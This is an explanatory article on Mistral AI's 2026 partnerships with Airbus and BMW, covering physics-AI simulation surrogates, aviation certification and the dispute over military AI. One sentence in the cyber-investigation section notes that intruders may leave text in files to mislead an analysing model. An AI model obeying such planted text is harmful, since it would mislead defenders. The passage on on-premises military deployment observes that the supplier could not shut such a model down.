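# Mistral's industrial AI deals with Airbus and BMW

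## The May 2026 announcements and the companies behind them

On 28 May 2026 Mistral AI, a French company that develops artificial intelligence models, held its first conference in Paris and announced partnerships with two of Europe's largest manufacturers. Airbus, which builds airliners, helicopters, military aircraft and spacecraft, agreed to license Mistral's whole product range. Airbus (2026) listed possible uses ranging from writing technical documents to defence work. BMW, the German carmaker, will work with Mistral to train AI on the carmaker's archive of simulated crashes. The aim is to make crash analysis better and faster, according to Fischer in BMW's announcement, *BMW Group and Mistral AI advance AI in crash simulation*.

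Neither customer disclosed a price. The Bloomberg report *Mistral signs Airbus and BMW as it brings AI to manufacturing*, by Berthelot and Mackenzie, puts the Airbus contract at five years; BMW gave no term. Hajdari (2026) pointed out in *Airbus and BMW strike deals with France’s Mistral* that both deals came as European companies were growing uneasy about relying on American AI suppliers, partly because American law can reach data on US-owned infrastructure. Mistral has presented itself as the European alternative since it released its first model.

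### Mistral and its open models

Arthur Mensch, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix founded Mistral in April 2023, when all three were in or near their early thirties. Mensch had worked at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and the other two had been researchers at Meta, according to Fortune (2025). BNN Bloomberg's *France’s Mistral AI raises $113 million in big EU startup debut* described their first funding round as one of the largest ever for a European company of its kind.

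The first model followed in September. Mistral AI's *Mistral 7B* (2023) introduced a language model, a program that has learned from a very large amount of text to predict what comes next in a passage. When given a question, it predicts an answer a fragment of a word at a time. During the learning stage, called training, a computer runs the model on many examples and adjusts its parameters, the numbers inside the model that determine its output, until the predictions improve. Mistral 7B has 7.3 billion parameters. Running the finished model to get answers is called inference. A company pays for training before anyone can use the model and for inference every time somebody does, so a popular model can cost more to run than to make.

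Mistral also used its first model to demonstrate fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller and more specific set of examples. The original Mistral 7B could continue a text but had not been specifically trained to follow instructions. Mistral's researchers fine-tuned it using only publicly available collections of instructions, and the result, Mistral 7B Instruct, beat every other chat model of its size on a standard test of conversation. A manufacturer with decades of its own engineering records would hope for a similar improvement from fine-tuning a model on them.

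Unlike most of its American rivals, the company gave the model away. Mistral released it with open weights, meaning that anyone can download its parameters (another word for weights), under Apache 2.0, a licence that allows nearly any use. The Next Web's *Paris-based Mistral releases first generative AI model* (2023) noted that people could run the model on their own machines. With a closed model, the customer sends text over the internet to the developer's computers and gets an answer back, but never has a copy of the model.

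Mistral AI's *Bringing open AI models to the frontier* (2023) argued that sending material to a closed model risks leaking intellectual property and leaves the supplier in charge of how the model behaves. A business that holds the weights can inspect and adapt the model. It can also run the model on-premises, on computers it owns or controls, which is appealing for a company with military secrets.

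Open weights and on-premises use don't have to go together. Anyone can run an open model on rented computers, and a supplier can give a paying customer the weights to run on the customer's premises without releasing them publicly. Mistral planned to sell models this second way from the beginning, promising in its founding statement both open releases and proprietary models that customers could install themselves. So the industrial deals are less of a break with the company's origins than they might look.

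Mistral grew from 15 people in 2023, when it began working with its first customer, the bank BNP Paribas, to 1,000 in May 2026, according to VentureBeat's *Mistral AI launches Vibe, expands into industrial AI* (2026). The €11.7 billion valuation cited during the week of the summit came from a funding round the previous September, described in Caisse des Dépôts' *Mistral AI raises €1.7B to accelerate technological progress with AI* (2025). A later round valued the company at more than €21 billion. AFP's *Mistral says would not interfere if its AI is used* (2026) reported from the summit that military customers, including the armed forces of France, Singapore and Luxembourg, accounted for 10 to 15 percent of Mistral's revenue.

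### Why Mensch wants to sell to engineers

Mensch, the chief executive, told the audience in Paris that the most important uses of AI are in research and development and in making physical objects, according to Quartz. He said AI already did well at office tasks and programming, but other kinds of engineers were "underserved".

Mensch gave a fuller version of the argument at ITF World, a conference run by the Belgian chip research centre imec. Vels (2026) reported it in *Mistral CEO on company's new direction* a few days after the summit. Programming suits AI because the feedback is quick. A model can write code, test it within minutes and try again. He thinks this explains much of AI's rapid improvement at software. In chemical engineering or chip manufacturing, people have to wait for a result, interpret the measurements and repeat the experiment, so learning by trial and error is slow.

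Engineers have had a partial answer to this for decades. They simulate how a prototype would behave rather than build and break every one. Mistral AI's *Introducing physics AI at Mistral* (2026) describes the usual routine. An engineer divides a computer drawing of the part into a mesh, a network of up to millions of small pieces, and specifies conditions such as where the part is fixed and what pushes on it. A program called a solver then uses the equations of physics to calculate how the metal bends, how the air flows or how the heat spreads at each piece. The engineer uses the results to decide whether the design is worth building.

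A single simulation can take hours to weeks, and it ties up expensive computers, software licences and specialists. Teams therefore test a handful of variants of a wing or a car body when they would like to test thousands, and they often settle for one that is good enough. Mistral proposes using what it calls physics AI, neural networks that learn from past simulations and then predict the result of a new one in seconds on a single graphics processor.

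If that works, engineers would get feedback on physical designs at a speed closer to what programmers have with code. How much closer is uncertain, because Mistral recommends keeping conventional solvers for verification and unusual cases.

A quick prediction is useful as a test only where it agrees with the slow calculation. At ITF World, Mensch went further and said that companies Mistral had bought could make simulations a hundred times cheaper and also much more accurate, because they use real data. The saving is plausible, but the gain in accuracy is harder to believe without figures. A network trained only on a solver's results has no obvious way to be more accurate than the solver, so the claim depends on what real measurements are included in the training data.

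The market described as "underserved" had some competition. Berthelot and Mackenzie mention PhysicsX, a British company that already builds AI simulation software for industry. ActuIA's *EDF, BMW, Airbus* (2026) cites a partnership that Anthropic, a large American AI developer, announced that same month with the Japanese group Hitachi. The partnership covers about 290,000 employees and sectors such as energy and transport. Mistral's strategy of selling language models and physics AI together is more distinctive.

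Physics AI is a separate technology, not a language model trained on simulation files, and Mistral says it designs, trains and tests the two in fundamentally different ways. Mistral launched a new agent at the summit that runs on its language models, and told AFP that it was working towards artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical system that would match or surpass people in every intellectual field. The summit therefore gives little support to Vels's interpretation of Mensch's speech, which was that the company wants to move away from language models.

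### The other announcements

Mistral used the same event to announce finished products, signed contracts and work that had barely started. Mistral AI's *AI Now Summit 2026* (2026) lists most of them, while the electricity company EDF and the shipping group CMA CGM published their own accounts.

| Announcement | What it was | Position on 28 May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral for Industrial Engineering | Product | Launched |
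| Vibe, an AI agent for office work and coding | Product | Available, replacing the Le Chat assistant |
| Les Ulis data centre, near Paris | Planned facility | Due to open in the third quarter of 2026 |
| Airbus | Signed agreement | Some work already under way |
| EDF | Signed agreement | Five-year term |
| BMW | Partnership | "First step", with no stated term |
| ASML | Early collaboration on engineering | Work had started |
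| CMA CGM | Existing agreement from April 2025 | New staff platform due from 1 June |

The Airbus and BMW announcements concern Mistral for Industrial Engineering, an offer that combines physics AI with language models, robotics and help from Mistral's own engineers. The physics AI came from Emmi AI, an Austrian startup that Mistral had agreed to buy only nine days earlier, according to LIAA's *Mistral AI acquires Latvian-co-founded physics AI platform Emmi AI* (2026). The first customers were probably buying joint development at least as much as finished software.

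ASML, the Dutch company whose machines print circuits onto chips, is both a customer of Mistral and an investor in it. It put €1.3 billion into Mistral in 2025 and became its main shareholder, with about 11 percent, according to Reuters' *Europe’s most valuable AI startup secures €1.7bn with ASML as lead investor* (2025). The engineering work covers the design of high-performance parts, neural networks that stand in for simulations, and control systems. Mistral said the work was meant to demonstrate that AI can create value in this setting, which suggests a trial.

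In a video at the summit, an ASML representative said that ASML and Mistral had developed a way of diagnosing faults in ASML's machines that was 120 times faster than the existing one, with similar accuracy. VentureBeat's account of the video gives no test conditions. The figure is encouraging about Mistral's work with technical knowledge, but it is not evidence about physics AI, because diagnosing faults is a different task from simulating a part.

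EDF, the French state-owned electricity company, signed a five-year deal. Its plan centres on conversational agents that can answer questions from the "technical memory" of the country's nuclear fleet and building sites (EDF, 2026). Staff would use them in maintenance, engineering and the construction of EPR2 reactors, the next generation of French nuclear plants. EDF will retain ownership of the data and keep it in its own data centres or a sovereign cloud, and the tools will be entirely separate from the systems that control the plants.

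The CMA CGM partnership was already a year old. Around twenty Mistral engineers had joined the group's teams in Marseille and at its media headquarters, according to CMA CGM's *AI Now Summit* (2026). The news in May was MAIA, a platform for building and running AI agents, which the group planned to roll out gradually to nearly 80,000 employees. CMA CGM is another investor, having backed Mistral in its first funding round, but it also has a partnership with Google and uses Microsoft's Copilot assistant.

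Some press coverage treated all of this as part of the industrial launch. The Next Web's *Mistral launches Industrial Engineering AI with Airbus, BMW and EDF* named EDF and CMA CGM as launch customers for the new engineering product. Mistral's own summary of the day mentions neither company, and the work the two describe is mostly searching records, answering questions and automating office tasks, which are jobs for language models. Of the customers in the announcements, only Airbus, BMW and ASML have stated plans to apply Mistral's AI to simulation.

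## What Airbus bought and where it plans to use it

### Licences, researchers and a say in the roadmap

Airbus bought access to everything Mistral sells. According to Airbus, the licences let it run the models on-premises, in "trusted clouds" or wherever makes sense for Airbus and its customers. The deal also guarantees Airbus access to Mistral's leading researchers and gives it influence over Mistral's product roadmap.

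The mention of customers is important because airlines and armed forces operate what Airbus builds. An air force, for example, would own the military transport that carried a model on board. A licence restricted to Airbus's own offices would rule out most of the on-board and defence ideas in the agreement.

Influence over the roadmap is the vaguest of the terms. It could mean a regular planning meeting or a contractual right to particular features. Airbus might use it to ask for things office customers rarely need, such as models small enough to run on an aircraft's computers. But Mistral has other large customers with their own requests, including ASML, a major shareholder, so Airbus's influence doesn't amount to control.

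The five-year term comes from news reports on the day of the summit, not from the release. Berthelot and Mackenzie, whose article draws on a Bloomberg TV interview with Mensch, described a five-year contract. AFP, which spoke to Mensch at the event, described a five-year partnership. Neither report attributes the number to a named person. Quartz repeated the figure, while ActuIA gave a term for the EDF deal but none for Airbus. Mistral AI's written summary also gives no term and refers only to supporting "the next decade of innovation".

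Two news organisations with separate access to Mensch published the same figure, so it is probably right and likely came from Mistral. The figure doesn't show whether Airbus has committed to five years of payments or can leave early.

In July, Airbus chose Scaleway, a cloud company owned by the French telecoms group Iliad, as one of its trusted clouds, signing a multi-year agreement to host sensitive industrial and defence applications. *Airbus picks Iliad's Scaleway for AI, defence work in sovereignty push* (Marchandon and Lo Nostro, 2026) reported that Airbus would move around 70 critical applications there by the end of 2028, and possibly as many as 900 over five to six years. Catherine Jestin, Airbus's chief digital officer, said Mistral's models already ran on Scaleway's infrastructure, which would speed up Airbus's AI work. Airbus will therefore not have to install every Mistral tool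 in its own buildings, although the most secret military work will probably stay there.

In May Airbus named four areas for the partnership: technical documents, engineering and design, AI on board aircraft and spacecraft, and defence. It called them "potential areas for collaboration" and added that work had begun in some, but did not say which.

### Technical documents

An airliner's pilots and maintenance crews rely on a huge set of instructions, which may need revising each time the design changes. Airbus wants to automate part of this writing for its commercial aircraft and helicopters. The system would draft text from engineering data and existing manuals, and specialists would check it.

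Pooja Narayan leads Airbus's AI fast track programme. Soon after the signing, she said the company expected advances in maintenance documents and in assistance to pilots in flight, according to Dubois in *Airbus' Link With Mistral AI Targets Documentation, Pilot Assistance*. Document work is the most likely of the four areas to have started by May, since it needs no new hardware and Mistral's language models were already available.

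In a made-up example, Airbus redesigns a bracket that holds a hydraulic pipe. The engineering record contains the old and new part numbers, the serial numbers of the aircraft that will get the new bracket, a drawing, and the torque to which the bolts should be tightened. The model receives this record, the current maintenance task and the house rules for writing manuals, then drafts a new task with steps to make the hydraulic system safe, remove the old bracket, fit the new one, tighten the bolts, and test for leaks.

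The draft could read well and still be dangerous. The model might write 21 newton metres where the record has 12, so a mechanic would overtighten the bolt. It might apply the instructions to every aircraft of the type when the new bracket fits only those built after a certain date. It might also leave out the warning to release the hydraulic pressure first, or add a step that belongs to a similar task elsewhere on the aircraft. Omissions are especially hard to spot because nothing on the page looks wrong.

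Ordinary software can catch some of these mistakes by comparing every part number, torque and serial number in the draft with the engineering database and rejecting any mismatch. Fabrice Valentin, who is in charge of AI strategy at Airbus, described this kind of arrangement in JDN's interview *Fabrice Valentin (Airbus)* (2026). He said AI can generate material that is then validated by purely deterministic tests, which apply fixed rules and always give the same result for the same input. AI agents can also use deterministic tools themselves, he said. He argued that with human control at the right point in the chain, Airbus can reach much higher certainty than people had thought possible with machine learning.

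The database comparison would catch the wrong torque and probably the wrong aircraft, but not the missing warning unless someone had written a rule requiring one. A technical author therefore has to check the draft against the engineering record, and an engineer who understands the hydraulic system has to confirm the procedure. For a risky task, it also makes sense for a mechanic to try the instructions on a real aircraft before Airbus publishes them.

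Under European law, the manufacturer, as holder of an aircraft's type certificate (the official approval of its design), must supply maintenance instructions and keep them up to date. It must also have controlled procedures for releasing them. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) itself approves the mandatory limits, such as the maximum life of a critical part. Maintenance companies must work from current instructions and report any that they find inaccurate or ambiguous. These duties apply whether a person or an AI model wrote the first draft.

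The saving depends on how long the checking takes. If an engineer has to reconstruct the whole procedure from the record to be sure of the draft, Airbus saves little more than the typing. After 99 good drafts in a row, the engineer may give the hundredth only a quick look. The best candidates for automation are probably revisions whose content can mostly be checked against a database, with people concentrating on the order of the steps and the warnings.

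### Engineering and design

Airbus's second area covers two jobs. One is to speed up design with AI-driven simulation, such as by optimising aircraft parts. Physics AI would predict how each of many possible part shapes responds to its loads, and engineers would check the best few with a conventional solver.

The other job is what Airbus calls "ad-hoc support" for engineers during development, testing and certification. This sounds like work for a language model. An engineer might give it test reports and a list of requirements and ask which requirements still lack evidence. The answer would need to link to the original documents so the engineer could check for missing test results, which matter more than bad wording.

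Airbus listed simulation only as a potential area, although The Next Web described the company as a launch customer for the engineering simulation part of Mistral's product. Almost four weeks later, Valentin told JDN that Airbus was going to explore the "very promising" field of physics AI with Mistral, so Airbus engineers were unlikely to be relying on Mistral's predictions for real parts already.

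Certification rules limit how Airbus can use a neural network's quick predictions. EASA's standards for large aeroplanes allow structural analysis to replace a test only where experience has shown the method to be reliable for that kind of structure, and a new neural network has no such record. Airbus could use one to choose between thirty bracket designs without seeking approval, because the chosen design would still go through established analysis and testing. Using the network's output as evidence that the bracket is strong enough would be much harder to justify.

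### AI on board aircraft and spacecraft

The release describes the third area more cautiously, saying that Airbus is only "exploring" the use of models on board aircraft and spacecraft. This is edge AI, which runs on the device itself and doesn't need a connection to a data centre. The example given is automatic object recognition. The model marks a vehicle or an obstacle in camera images, which gives the crew a better picture of what is around the aircraft.

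Spacecraft may be the easier place to start. A satellite that can identify what is in its images can send down the useful ones and discard those full of cloud, and analysts can check what arrives. Nobody is on board, and EASA doesn't certify satellites. Engineers still have to deal with radiation, limited power and hardware that is almost impossible to repair.

Airliners have to meet a far stricter standard, and Valentin told JDN that the gap is "gigantic". Airbus traditionally works to a requirement of 10⁻⁹, which he described as a search for absolute certainty. This is the limit on catastrophic failures in the rules for large aeroplanes. Any single type of failure that could destroy the aircraft must have an average probability of around one in a billion per flight hour, or less. A fleet of 10,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would fly 30 million hours annually, so at the permitted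 rate one such failure would occur about every 33 years.

No test programme could show directly that a neural network is this reliable. If failures happen at random at a rate of λ per hour, the probability of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). To be 95 percent confident that the rate is below 10⁻⁹, an engineer would need about three billion hours without a failure, which the same imaginary fleet would take a hundred years to fly.

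The same arithmetic applies to conventional aircraft software. Certifiers deal with it by examining how the manufacturer designed the software and whether backup systems would contain a failure. Engineers can trace each requirement to the code that fulfils it and then to a test. They can't do this with a neural network, because an ability such as "recognise a truck on the runway" is spread over millions of parameters set during training, not written in particular lines of code.

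Valentin said that certifiers want complete transparency about the algorithms and visibility of the whole technical chain. He contrasted Airbus's deterministic systems with AI's probabilistic models, but this is a little too simple, because engineers can freeze a network's parameters so that the same image always produces the same answer. The harder problem is that nobody can test every image a camera might capture, and a network that handles a thousand runways correctly may fail on the next one in low sun.

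EASA has been developing an answer to this. Its 2024 guidance sorts machine learning into levels by how much the human does. At level 1, the AI assists a person, for example by highlighting an object or suggesting an option. At level 2, the person and the AI work as a team, and the AI can carry out some actions under human oversight. EASA covered these two levels and left more autonomous systems, level 3, for later. It also assumed that training ends before the system enters service, so a model could not keep learning from flights.

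For a system that spots vehicles on a runway, the guidance would require roughly the following:

1. The manufacturer defines what the system is for and the conditions in which it must work, such as types of airport, weather, light and camera position.
2. Safety engineers work out what would happen if the system missed a vehicle or reported one that wasn't there. The worse the effect, the stronger the evidence has to be.
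3. The developers show that their training images are accurate and represent those conditions, and they keep separate images for testing.
4. They test the trained model, and then test it again after installing it on the aircraft's computer, because shrinking a model to fit can change its answers.
5. Human factors specialists check that pilots can understand the output and recognise when not to trust it. The aircraft also needs a way to detect conditions outside those the model was built for, and to record data for investigators.

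The guidance isn't binding. In November 2025 EASA opened a consultation, running into 2026, on specifications that would make these ideas a formal part of aviation regulation, again for levels 1 and 2. It planned to follow this with a second proposal fitting them into the rules for particular fields, such as aircraft design and flight operations. The EU's general AI law mostly leaves aviation to these specialised rules, but the European Commission must take the law's requirements for high-risk AI into account when writing them. For now, a manufacturer that wants machine learning in a cockpit has to agree with EASA, project by project, on what evidence will be enough.

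A level 1 system may not have to meet the 10⁻⁹ figure on its own. If its failure would add to the crew's workload without endangering the aircraft, the limit could be closer to one failure per 100,000 flight hours. That limit is justified only if the pilots would notice the error. A crew that has watched the system be right for two years may look out of the window less carefully, making the human check weaker than assumed in the safety analysis.

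Valentin's caution is somewhat at odds with Narayan's hope for pilot assistance. Valentin told JDN that automating aircraft remained long-term research when discussing DragonFly, an experimental project on autonomous capabilities by Airbus's innovation subsidiary UpNext. Its first phase ended some years ago, and much of the demonstration work it led to concerns landing by camera. He said the project showed that AI needs testing in real conditions before anyone considers a commercial product.

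The two statements are compatible if pilot assistance starts with simple tools. European rules let airlines use some apps on pilots' tablets without certifying them as part of the aircraft, provided a malfunction would have no more than a minor effect on safety. A tool that finds the right page of a manual might qualify, but a system that shows the crew whether the runway is clear would need full certification.

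Language models pose an additional certification problem because it is much harder to tell a certifier what a model learned from a vast quantity of general text than to identify the labelled runway images used to train a vision system. Having the weights on its own computers would not by itself give Airbus this information. Its access to Mistral's researchers may be more useful here than the licences, especially if the two companies train small specialised models together. Marchandon and Lo Nostro reported that Airbus plans to use Mistral's technology in certified aviation systems as well as for military applications.

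AI could be approved for military aircraft sooner than for civil ones, because EASA's civil rules don't cover military aircraft and national military authorities decide what may fly. Dassault Aviation announced in September 2026 that it had flight-tested two AI algorithms on its Rafale fighter, one developed by its own engineers (Guillot, 2026, *Dassault Aviation a testé deux IA souveraines à bord du Rafale*). Airbus and Mistral have not announced anything together that is as far along, though a flight test is still far from approval for routine use.

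### Defence work and the move into cybersecurity

For the fourth area, Airbus gave the examples of cyber investigation and a coding assistant, both running in highly secure on-premises installations.

In a cyber investigation, the model would read records of network activity, alerts and suspicious files. It could then propose a timeline of the attack or suggest which machines to examine next, and a human analyst would check its suggestions against the original records. The analyst has to look for ordinary mistakes and also consider that an intruder may have left text in a file to mislead the model.

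The coding assistant would take existing software and a request, and produce changes for a developer to review. The deterministic tests that Valentin described are already routine in programming, since developers can compile the code and run it against known cases. He also used the future tense for this project in his JDN interview, saying that Mistral was going to develop a coding agent for military applications inside Airbus's defence subsidiary, so the agent had apparently not yet been built in June.

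Airbus has been developing and testing language models for military decision-making with the armed forces, so Mistral's tools will have to fit into existing work. In June, Airbus (2026) described a framework for AI agents that lets military staff create a situation report or start a complex simulation with a command in ordinary language. The framework divides a complicated task into smaller pieces and gives each to a specialised agent.

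In November the cooperation expanded to cybersecurity, according to La Lettre's *Airbus décline son accord avec Mistral AI dans la cybersécurité* (2026). The article is filed under Stormshield, a French network security company in the Airbus group, so the new work is probably being done there. The May agreement already mentioned cyber investigation for military purposes. Working through Stormshield would move Mistral's models towards products that Airbus sells to other organisations.

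By then Mistral had a suitable product. Mensch had told AFP in May that a cybersecurity product for companies would arrive within the year. In late October Orange Cyberdefense, the security arm of the French telecoms group Orange, announced early access to a version of Mistral Large 4 optimised for security work. Boursorama's *Orange Cyberdefense annonce un partenariat avec Mistral sur la cybersécurité* (2026) listed penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission) and analysing security incidents as possible uses. Orange Cyberdefense promised access controls, activity records and human supervision, and said its experts would remain responsible for all critical actions. Similar conditions would make sense at Airbus, where a mistaken response to an attack could shut down a production line.

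Mensch also has a political argument for using a European supplier here. He told a French commission of inquiry that the army should not let Mythos, an Anthropic model that is very good at finding security holes, scan its code, because the dependency would be almost impossible to reverse. The Decoder's *Mistral CEO Arthur Mensch warns France against letting Anthropic's Mythos scan military* also reported his claim that Mistral's models could find the same vulnerabilities. The worry about dependency is reasonable, since a scan reveals both the code and its weaknesses. The claim of equal ability deserves more skepticism because it comes from a competitor. If it is wrong, a defender using Mistral's models may miss holes that an attacker with a stronger model finds.

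### The dispute over military AI

Mistral says the customer decides how to use its technology in war. "Choices about deployment and usage are not our business," Mensch told AFP on the day of the Airbus announcement. He said a defence ministry has considerably more legitimacy to make such decisions than a technology supplier, and he distanced himself from "ideologues" who disagree. But he accepted that Mistral is responsible for choosing whom it works with.

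The possible uses go beyond the two in Airbus's release. Mensch said Mistral's agents, which can combine large amounts of data from different sources, were useful in military headquarters and for tactical coordination on the battlefield. AFP added that smaller Mistral models could go into drones and other weapons that are more effective if they can act autonomously.

Mistral already works with Helsing, a European defence company, on models for military equipment. The two announced their partnership at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. It centres on vision-language-action models, which turn images and instructions into actions. Mistral's *Helsing develops next-generation AI systems for European defense* (2026) says these should help defence platforms understand their surroundings, communicate with operators and make rapid decisions. Helsing has already put AI into Eurofighter combat jets,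 according to The Next Web's *Mistral’s Arthur Mensch directly rebuts Pope Leo on AI in warfare* (2026).

Three days before the summit, Pope Leo had warned against using AI in warfare and urged international regulation to curb AI development. RTÉ's *Mistral defends military AI, expands data centres* (2026) reported that Mensch, asked about this, replied that "we're all for peace" but that Europe's adversaries were using AI and Europe needed its own capabilities. The Next Web concluded that the two men don't strictly contradict each other, because both accept self-defence and reject offensive use. They differ on how strict the limits on lethal AI should be when an adversary may not respect them.

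Mensch's reply is a good reason for Europe to have some kind of military AI, but it is much less help in deciding which kinds. An army could use a model to find intruders in its networks and summarise reports, and still refuse to let one select human targets. The existence of dangerous adversaries doesn't determine where to draw this line, and international rules of the kind the Pope wants would be one way to draw it for both sides.

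Other objections come from within the AI industry. Anthropic tried to stop the American government from using its models for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, which led to a legal fight with the Pentagon. Staff at Google DeepMind have protested against the sale of their technology to Israeli and US forces. Both objections assume that a developer knows its models' weaknesses better than a general does and shares responsibility for foreseeable harm. Mensch's answer about legitimacy is persuasive where an elected government controls the army and courts can review what it does. It is weaker for a government without those checks, so much depends on how carefully Mistral chooses its customers, and Mensch gave no criteria for choosing them.

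On-premises installation makes the choice of customer matter even more. A supplier that runs a model on its own servers can see unusual activity and cut off access. Once the weights are on a military network with no outside connection, the supplier can do neither. Mensch told AFP that AI running out of control was not a concern because "we always deploy models and systems in environments where we can unplug them". But he also guaranteed customers "total sovereignty over weapons operation", so in a secure military installation only the customer could shut the model down.

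## How neural networks learn to approximate physics simulations

Airbus and BMW both want Mistral's help with simulation. For this, Mistral offers neural surrogates, which are networks that predict a solver's result without running the solver. Crashes are among the hardest events to predict this way because of how conventional crash simulations work.

### Inside a crash simulation

Engineers simulate crashes with the finite element method, in which the small pieces of the mesh are called elements and the points where they meet are called nodes. A car body is mostly sheet metal, so most of its elements are flat patches, often 5 to 10 mm across. The engineer gives each patch a thickness and a material, then sets the car moving towards a wall or a pole. The solver repeats one cycle until the crash is over:

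1. From the positions of the nodes, it works out how far each element has stretched, sheared or bent.
2. A material law converts that deformation into stress. Steel springs back from a small stretch but stays bent after a large one, and it resists more strongly when the deformation is fast.
3. The solver looks for surfaces that have touched, such as an engine against a bulkhead or a folded rail against itself, and adds forces to keep them from passing through each other.
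4. It adds up the forces on each node and divides by the node's mass to get its acceleration.
5. It updates the node's velocity, v′ = v + aΔt, and then its position, x′ = x + v′Δt, where a is the acceleration and Δt is the length of the time step.

Material laws and contact make a crash hard to predict. Doubling a light load on a bracket bends it about twice as far, but in a crash, a rail that folds neatly at one thickness may buckle sideways if it is slightly thinner. NVIDIA's *Training AI Physics Models for Transient Structural Mechanics Simulations* adds two more difficulties. Metal can fracture at microscopic manufacturing defects, and an airbag inflates within 20 to 30 milliseconds.

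The time steps also have to be extremely short. An impact travels through metal as a wave, at the speed of sound in that metal, while the solver passes force only from an element to its immediate neighbours in each cycle. If the real wave could cross more than one element during a step, the calculation would fall behind the physics and its errors would grow until the results were meaningless. This sets the limit

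Δt ≤ L/c

where L is the length of the smallest element and c is the wave speed, about 5,000 metres per second in steel. With 5 mm elements, the step can be at most 0.005/5,000 seconds, which is one microsecond. A crash that lasts 100 milliseconds therefore needs about 100,000 steps.

Halving the width of the patches gives the solver about eight times as much work, because there are four times as many patches and the longest permitted time step is halved. A single 1 mm element anywhere in the mesh would cut the time step for the whole car to a fifth of a microsecond. A full-vehicle simulation can take more than 15 hours on 16 processors, according to *Automotive Crash Dynamics Modeling Accelerated with Machine Learning* (Nabian, Chavare and colleagues, 2025).

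### Learning from finished simulations

To train a surrogate, engineers first choose a set of designs that vary in, for example, the thickness of some parts or the curve of a door sill. They run each design through the solver. The network takes the undamaged shape and whatever else varied as inputs, and learns to predict the fields that the solver computed. A field is a quantity with a value at every point, such as the air pressure over a car's surface or the distance each node has moved.

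A loss function measures the gap between prediction and target as one number. For crash simulations, this number is typically the average squared distance between each node's predicted position and the position the solver calculated. Squaring makes a 10 mm error count a hundred times as much as a 1 mm error. The training program calculates how a small change to each of the network's parameters would affect the loss, then adjusts them all slightly to reduce it. It repeats this over thousands of passes through the data, known as epochs.

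A large network can memorise a few hundred simulations, so a low error on the training designs is weak evidence that it will predict new designs accurately. Researchers hold back some designs as a validation set, which they use to decide when to stop training, and others as a test set to measure the trained network's error.

They can then express the error in several ways, and the choice can make the same network look good or bad. Keum and Warey (2026) used four common ones at General Motors in *Adapting Automotive Aerodynamics Surrogates to New Vehicle Families via Transfer Learning*. In an invented example, three cars have a true air drag of 380, 400 and 420 newtons. Network A predicts 385, 400 and 410. Network B predicts 420, 440 and 460, always 40 too high.

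| Measure | How to calculate it | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error | Average size of the errors | 5 N | 40 N |
| Root-mean-square error (RMSE) | Square the errors, average them, take the square root | 6.5 N | 40 N |
| Relative L2 error | Root of the summed squared errors, divided by the root of the summed squared true values | 1.6% | 10% |
| R² | 1 minus the ratio of the summed squared errors to the true values' summed squared distances from their average | 0.84 | −5 |

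An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, and an R² of 0 means doing no better than predicting the average for every car. Network B's R² is far below zero because its 10 percent bias is larger than the differences between the cars, but it still ranks the three cars correctly. An engineer could use either network to pick the car with the least drag, but could not rely on Network B to check whether a design meets a fixed limit.

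### Graph networks and transformers

Crash researchers mostly use two kinds of network. One is a graph network, such as MeshGraphNet, which follows the connections in the mesh. For each node, it stores a list of numbers describing properties such as position and thickness. In each round, it calculates a "message" for every connection from the numbers at both ends, then adds up the messages arriving at each node to update that node's list.

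This resembles the way force passes between neighbouring pieces of metal, so graph networks are good at local detail. They are weaker over long distances because information travels only 15 cm after 15 rounds on a mesh with 10 mm spacing, and a car is more than four metres long. More rounds would carry information further but make the network slower and harder to train.

A transformer lets every point use information directly from every other point. It does this through attention, the mechanism behind language models, which calculates how relevant each of the other points is and combines their information accordingly. This is difficult on large meshes because of the number of pairs, which reaches 160 billion for a mesh of 400,000 nodes.

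Transolver, a transformer for physics problems, gets around this by sorting the nodes into groups, 128 of them in Nabian and colleagues' version. A node can belong partly to several groups. The network averages the nodes in each group into one summary, applies attention to the summaries and then distributes the result back to the nodes. It learns the groups during training, and they might correspond to crumpling metal or to parts that are moving without bending. But Transolver doesn't use the mesh connections. *Crash Assessment via Mesh-Based Graph Neural Networks and Physics-Aware Attention* (Curtosi, Ruiz Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) argues that this makes sharp local folds harder to preserve.

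### Emmi AI and its models of airflow

Emmi AI, the startup that Mistral bought for its physics AI, began in Linz in 2024 and became known for transformers that model airflow. Emmi AI (2026) announced the sale on 19 May. Its team of more than 30 researchers and engineers in Austria, Germany and Lithuania was to join Mistral that month, and Linz would become a Mistral office. In *Emmi joins Mistral to accelerate the AI-native industry* (2026), Mistral AI described a "definitive agreement" and said the purchase would also give its research access to "unique industrial data".

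Neither company disclosed the price. Invest in Austria's *Mistral AI acquires Austrian AI startup Emmi AI* (2026) cites unnamed insiders who put it in the hundreds of millions, so the figure is only a rumour. It would be a steep rise for a company that had raised a €15 million seed round 13 months earlier.

Emmi AI's method belongs to a family called Universal Physics Transformers. *NeuralCFD* (Bleeker, Dorfer and colleagues, 2025) points out that as few as 27 design parameters can describe a wide range of ordinary cars, while a detailed simulation of the air around one car has more than a hundred million cells. It should therefore be possible to compress the shape and calculate the airflow only at the points an engineer wants.

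The network predicts airflow around a car in three stages. First, it picks random points on the car's surface, called supernodes, and gathers information from the surface around each one. Transformer layers then combine the supernodes into a compact description of the shape. Finally, a decoder uses that description and the coordinates of any point to predict the pressure or air velocity there. Each prediction is independent, so a graphics processor can make millions in parallel.

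The network was tested on DrivAerML, a public collection of car simulations with about 160 million cells each. It predicted values at all 8.8 million cells on a car's surface within seconds on one graphics processor, and the drag and lift calculated from those predictions were almost identical to the solver's. Training the network first on less accurate simulations, which take less computing power, more than halved the number of high-accuracy simulations it needed.

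Later in 2025, Emmi AI replaced this version with the Anchored-Branched Universal Physics Transformer (AB-UPT). It has separate branches for the car's surface and the surrounding air, which exchange information. Within the branches, attention compares a small sample of "anchor" points with one another and every other point only with the anchors. With 10,000 anchors and 100 million points, this takes about a trillion comparisons, instead of ten thousand trillion if every point were compared with every other.

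The design, introduced in the paper *AB-UPT*, also has some physics built in. The laws of flow require as much vorticity (the local spin of the air) to enter any small region as leaves it, and the model calculates vorticity in a form that always obeys this rule.

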